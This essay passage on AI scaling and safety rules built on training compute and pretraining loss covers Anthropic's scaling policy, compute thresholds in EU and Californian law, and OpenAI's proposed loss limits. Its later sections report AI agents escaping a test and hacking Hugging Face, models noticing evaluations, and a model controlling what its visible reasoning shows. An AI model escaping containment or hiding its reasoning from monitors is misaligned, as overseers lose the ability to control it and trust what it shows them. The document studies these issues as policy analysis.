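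*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on why showing that something can be built can matter more than explaining how to build it. The most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and once that was public, other countries needed only a few years to build their own. In 2020 Branwen thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, because so few organisations believed in scaling. A note added to *The Scaling Hypothesis* in October 2025 answers "Roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 had set one off.

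Hao's reporting suggests that GPT-3 persuaded researchers first, and ChatGPT later persuaded some company leaders. After GPT-3, DeepMind moved more of its resources into language models. Jeff Dean urged colleagues at Google to pool their computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request. Chinese companies treated large models as one project among many until ChatGPT showed that they could make money.

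The history so far weakens the believers' common reply that someone else would soon have done the same. Baidu published smooth scaling curves in 2017, and Google had invented the transformer and had far more computing power than OpenAI, but neither made the bet. DeepMind trained Gopher within months of GPT-3, but after seeing GPT-3 work. Still, the price of computation was falling and the methods were public, so someone would eventually have made the bet. One forecaster who extrapolated a standard language benchmark in 2021 thought GPT-3 had arrived one or two years early, while a critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. Both figures are rough guesses, but a year or more is a lot if safety research is short of time.

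Amodei's plan to build fast and release slowly did not work out as he described it. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected customers in June 2020, within weeks of announcing it, so it used little of its lead to make the model safe. Anthropic later trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This delay did not slow the field. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude soon afterwards.

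Critics also say that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe that the company would not push the frontier, and that it then released models it advertised as pushing it. *Core views* makes a weaker commitment, saying that Anthropic must make every effort to avoid accelerating dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on outdated systems. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, called the document unpersuasive because it never discusses the pressure on founders, funders and employees to go faster, or how the company's actions would affect other laboratories. Those omissions look serious given what happened over the next three years.

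### Does safety research need frontier models?

The main defence of building large models is that safety researchers need them. Anthropic gives four reasons. The worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change with scale, and a convincing warning would have to come from a real dangerous model. Anthropic also says that renting access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers have to look inside a model and retrain it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise says that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models.

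This defence is partly right. Nobody could have tested constitutional AI on GPT-1, and Legg had already seen how little anyone could do without a concrete system. But the argument supports having access to frontier models, which does not require building them first. A developer could let outside researchers inspect and retrain its models under supervision. Capable open-weight models have also become common, so by 2026 much of this work no longer required a frontier laboratory. The case remains strong for dangers that only the newest models pose, which are the most important ones for the argument.

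It is also unclear whether the benefits of the research outweighed the harm from the race. OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase, but nobody has measured that ratio. The best available sign is that, by December 2026, Pachocki at OpenAI and Kaplan at Anthropic were publicly discussing how to measure progress in order to limit its pace. They would have little reason to do that if they were confident that safety was keeping up.

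### The hardware overhang

The other reply is that waiting could make things worse. Chips would keep getting cheaper while nobody used them for large training runs, and AI could advance suddenly once somebody did. People call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. Christiano's 2016 essay listed a large overhang among the conditions that would make the situation riskier. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less spare compute to use.

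The computing power used by a typical AI program has jumped suddenly before. It stayed flat for decades while chips improved, and researchers later caught up by increasing it enormously within a few years. Someone who believes in scale can say it was lucky that they caught up while the systems were too weak to be dangerous.

How large a jump would follow a pause depends on what stops. Suppose developers hold spending on their largest runs constant for two years, while methods improve threefold a year and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. The first run after the pause would have

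3² × 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 16

times as much effective compute as the last one before it. That is a little more than a normal year's growth, arriving all at once. Without the pause, growth of twelvefold a year would have given 12², or 144 times as much. So AI would jump, but to a point well short of where it would otherwise have been. If companies went on buying chips at the usual rate, the jump could be as large as 144-fold, which would return AI to the old trend without overtaking it.

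The overhang therefore makes progress more sudden but not earlier. It is a good argument against a pause that people waste and then end abruptly, but a much weaker one if they use the pause for safety research and end it gradually, or if the pause also covers buying chips and developing new methods. The jump might also be smaller than this calculation suggests, because finding new methods takes large experiments and a pause could slow that work.

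The reply also depends on the supply of chips growing at the same rate either way. That was a fairly reasonable assumption in 2018, when AI used a small part of the world's computing power. Since then, investors have funded much of the new hardware because large models succeeded. Scaling early used up one overhang and led to far more computing capacity than there would have been without it.

OpenAI accidentally provided a small test of the overhang argument. If gw is right that the company stalled on pretraining and then caught up, the sharp fall in its loss in 2026 is roughly what the argument would predict. However, general measures of ability showed no matching jump, and one company stalling while its rivals continue is a poor model of a pause by everyone.

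Constant scaling has not prevented sudden gains either. OpenAI's o1 was far better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o, although developers had not paused beforehand. They had found a better way to train models like those they already had, and no amount of earlier spending on chips could have achieved that improvement sooner.

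## Safety rules written in compute and loss

If ability grows predictably with training, a developer or government can decide in advance how large a model must be before extra precautions begin. Several safety rules written since 2023 take this approach, using a quantity the developer can know before anyone uses the model, such as its training compute or loss, as a warning of danger.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

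Anthropic, whose founders believed in both scale and its dangers, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025) compares to the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level specifies the safeguards Anthropic must have ready before a model acquires certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic tests its models for those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, to measure how much more often they succeed with it.

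Such tests take time, so the policy specified when to repeat them. Anthropic promised to do so after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. If a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra compute. A developer can measure it by using the old methods' scaling curve to find how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model's loss. On OpenAI's 2020 curve, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 7 percent. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as Forethought's figures imply, it quadruples about every seven months.

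The policy also included a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to set its warning signs early enough that a model showing them would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The margin was larger than the interval between tests, so training could continue while the tests ran. But it is safe only if dangerous abilities develop gradually, and some other abilities had not developed gradually.

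Within a year, the fourfold rule had missed a notable improvement. Anthropic reported in June 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than its previous best model but had not reached the fourfold mark. The company ran the safety tests anyway. The next two Sonnet models were even more capable but had the same pretraining loss, so a trigger based on that loss alone would not have required new tests.

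Later versions of the policy relied less on compute. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger for areas relevant to serious risks, but replaced the three-month deadline with six months' worth of accumulated improvements from later training. The February 2026 version organised Anthropic's reviews around public risk reports, due every three to six months. It also dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, because Anthropic now thought a careful developer that stopped alone might leave AI development to less careful ones. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview that spring included a version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which combines test results regardless of how much compute produced them.

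### The legal thresholds

Laws need a number that companies and courts can apply without a private scaling curve, so legislators chose ordinary compute.

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
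| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about risks and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4's training compute was above the European threshold but about a fifth of the American ones. The largest training runs of 2025 exceeded all of these thresholds.

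The European law presumes that a model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", but the developer can argue that its model doesn't. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, or change the threshold as methods improve. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a law on frontier models too.

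### Why regulators chose compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens, before there is a model to test. The developer also has to reserve the chips well in advance. A regulator who learns of the plan can ask for safeguards before training starts, when the plan is still fairly easy to change.

A large run is also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 of them. That many chips leave traces in sales records, cloud contracts and electricity use, which an inspector can compare with what the developer reports.

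A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a threshold at that level affects almost no university groups or small companies. At 10²⁵ the cost is about $14 million, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by June 2025. A compute threshold can serve as an easy-to-apply first filter even if it predicts danger poorly, provided that crossing it triggers only tests and reports. The rule then wastes some effort on harmless models, but missing a dangerous one is a more serious failure.

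### What a fixed number misses

As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models without reaching a fixed compute threshold. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer in December 2026 needs only about a thirtieth of the compute that the same result took when President Biden signed the executive order. To cover the same level of ability, the threshold would have to fall over that period from 10²⁶ operations to about 3 × 10²⁴. At the slowest published estimate of improvement, 1.6-fold a year, it would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁵.

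The European and Californian rules count the compute used after pretraining, so developers can't avoid them by moving work to a later stage. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while barely adding to its total compute, and longer reasoning adds ability without any training compute.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a related objection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that also relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets the same threshold but imposes much lighter duties.

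### Frontier models below the threshold

Sam McCandlish gave a concrete example of these objections on 4 December 2026, when he disclosed on X that most of that year's Claude models had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

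By that count, most of the year's Claude models fall below the threshold in SB 53. Anthropic is still subject to the law if even one of its models is above the threshold, and "most" suggests that some are. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that these are the large Mythos and Fable models, and perhaps Opus 5.5. But California requires a public report before release only for models above the threshold, so a company can be subject to the law and still release many of its best models without having to publish one.

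The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers some models that California's misses, such as one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Without exact figures, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many Claude models also fall below the European threshold.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thinks algorithms produced much of the recent progress, and that regulators should also consider a model's abilities and how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. The new number lies between the two adjusted thresholds above, so it roughly makes up for the progress since 2023. It won't for long, because at threefold yearly improvement a threshold has to fall by another factor of ten every 25 months.

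McCandlish's disclosure is also an advertisement for Anthropic's training efficiency, which is a reason for some caution. But he acknowledged that publishing it hurt Anthropic competitively, and he expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. According to 机器之心, Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. A limit on each run also leaves out the compute used for experiments and for generating training data.

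A security incident had already raised doubts about California's SB 53. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributes this to the law's reliance on the compute threshold. That may be only part of the explanation, because the law also limits reportable incidents mostly to those that involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, and lowering the compute threshold would not change that limit.

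OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He announced further steps towards mandatory standards in November.

Lower compute requirements also make international agreements harder to enforce. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal in which developers would share new training methods openly because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, a tenth as many as a run of 10²⁶, and is much easier to hide. How serious this is depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. The commenter who guessed at the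 larger Claude models thinks that matching the best of them may take 10²⁶ FLOP or more, even with the newest methods.

### Pachocki's common limits

A limit on loss still works as algorithms improve, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss just as extra compute does. Pachocki proposed such a limit in November 2026, in the essay that published OpenAI's losses. It resembles the trigger in Anthropic's first policy, but developers would share it, and reaching it would mean stopping until they had achieved a specific goal.

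He suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each developer would promise not to cross the current limit until a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour had been reached. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second model check the reasoning a model writes before answering for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

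Pachocki expects this kind of monitoring to become less reliable as models improve, and expects models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He likes loss as a measure partly because it doesn't depend on how much of the development AI has automated. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, and they can't cover abilities nobody has thought to test, whereas a falling loss is at least a sign that such abilities may be coming.

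He said that further transformative abilities should appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code, but he didn't propose an exact limit. According to 机器之心, the company's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 in November. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI will enter that range in about two and a half months and pass through it about six weeks later. At the slower rate of 2022 to 2025, reaching the range would take about a year and a half. A limit at 0.70 would therefore leave very little time to develop a new kind of monitoring before developers had to stop.

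According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, described perplexity as a natural measure for limits. Others immediately asked how to compare companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower.

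Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters. One splits them into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while the other makes 320 tokens and has a loss of 0.625. Multiplying gives

250 × 0.80 = 320 × 0.625 = 200

so both have a loss of 0.20 per character. Dividing the total by the number of characters removes the difference, provided that both companies test on the same text. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal. Comparing the companies is therefore one of the easier problems to solve.

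### What a loss limit would leave open

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, examined a simple version in which companies would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this would be worth doing, but that other ways to slow development would work better.

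A developer could cheat a rule based on loss by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test text, although the model remains useful for almost everything. A very small probability also works. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, its average loss rises by 0.05, which is more than the difference in loss between OpenAI's best released model and its best unreleased one.

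Auditors would easily catch this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. An auditor could read the training code and data, or briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It might still be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company could have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to split text differently. Pachocki didn't say who would judge such cases, and Larsen and colleagues want an independent body to do it.

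Under the limit, companies could keep finding better pretraining methods that they couldn't yet use. Someone might steal those methods, or a company might use them all at once when the limit ended. This is the overhang argument applied to unused knowledge instead of unused chips. If methods improve threefold a year, a six-month limit would store up progress equivalent to 1.7 times as much compute, and a two-year limit nine times as much. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay can still be worthwhile if the time gained matters more than the faster progress afterwards. They would also limit research into pretraining methods. That would shrink the overhang, but compliance would be much harder to check than a model's loss.

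Most seriously, the limit might come too late. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that reinforcement learning could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build better ones without a lower pretraining loss. This doesn't make the limit harmful, but a lasting slowdown would need other measures as well.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers capping the compute that companies use for AI research, or requiring a delay before they use a new model. Either measure would slow the search for better methods, which a limit on what a company trains doesn't do directly.

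### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The clearest is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, and a company could obey it and still make rapid progress.

Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to make loss a less accurate measure. As 机器之心 explains, a developer can make the loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective or formatting the training data differently from the test text. None of these changes has to harm the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so raising it costs the company almost nothing, and a developer might make these changes without thinking of them as cheating.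 Making a model score badly on ability tests is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to notice a lie.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make training riskier, because developers would have a reason to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to a smaller model. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring, and heavy training magnifies the effect of a scoring flaw in any one of them. Kaplan also thinks that more capable pretrained models learn good behaviour more easily from alignment training.

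Anthropic's evidence comes from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend is consistent, but Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The audit also leaves out the comparison that matters most for the argument, between a small model with heavy reinforcement learning and an equally capable large model with less. A loss limit would lead developers to choose the small model, but the audit can't show which is safer because it compared four models of increasing ability.

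OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this and admits that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk. Nobody has measured the two effects against each other, so the disagreement about risk remains open. There is much stronger support for the objection that loss leaves much of a model's ability unmeasured.

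### Measuring the finished model and its use

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements that cover later training. One is a broad index of the finished model's ability. Others assess whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research people still direct. Lorica likewise thinks the amount of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

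These measures track the danger more closely than compute or loss, but they give less advance notice. A developer can calculate compute before training and measure loss before reinforcement learning, while an index of ability requires a finished model. By then the company has paid for the model and may be using it internally. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, and a company's estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research depends on judgement.

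Kaplan therefore also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, so they can test unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this. The same article describes Dario Amodei's idea for a waiting period between the end of training and a model's first use in AI research. Outsiders could check a fixed number of days more easily than a loss, and the wait would also apply to gains from reinforcement learning. In late November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, although no compute threshold or shared loss limit required the delay.
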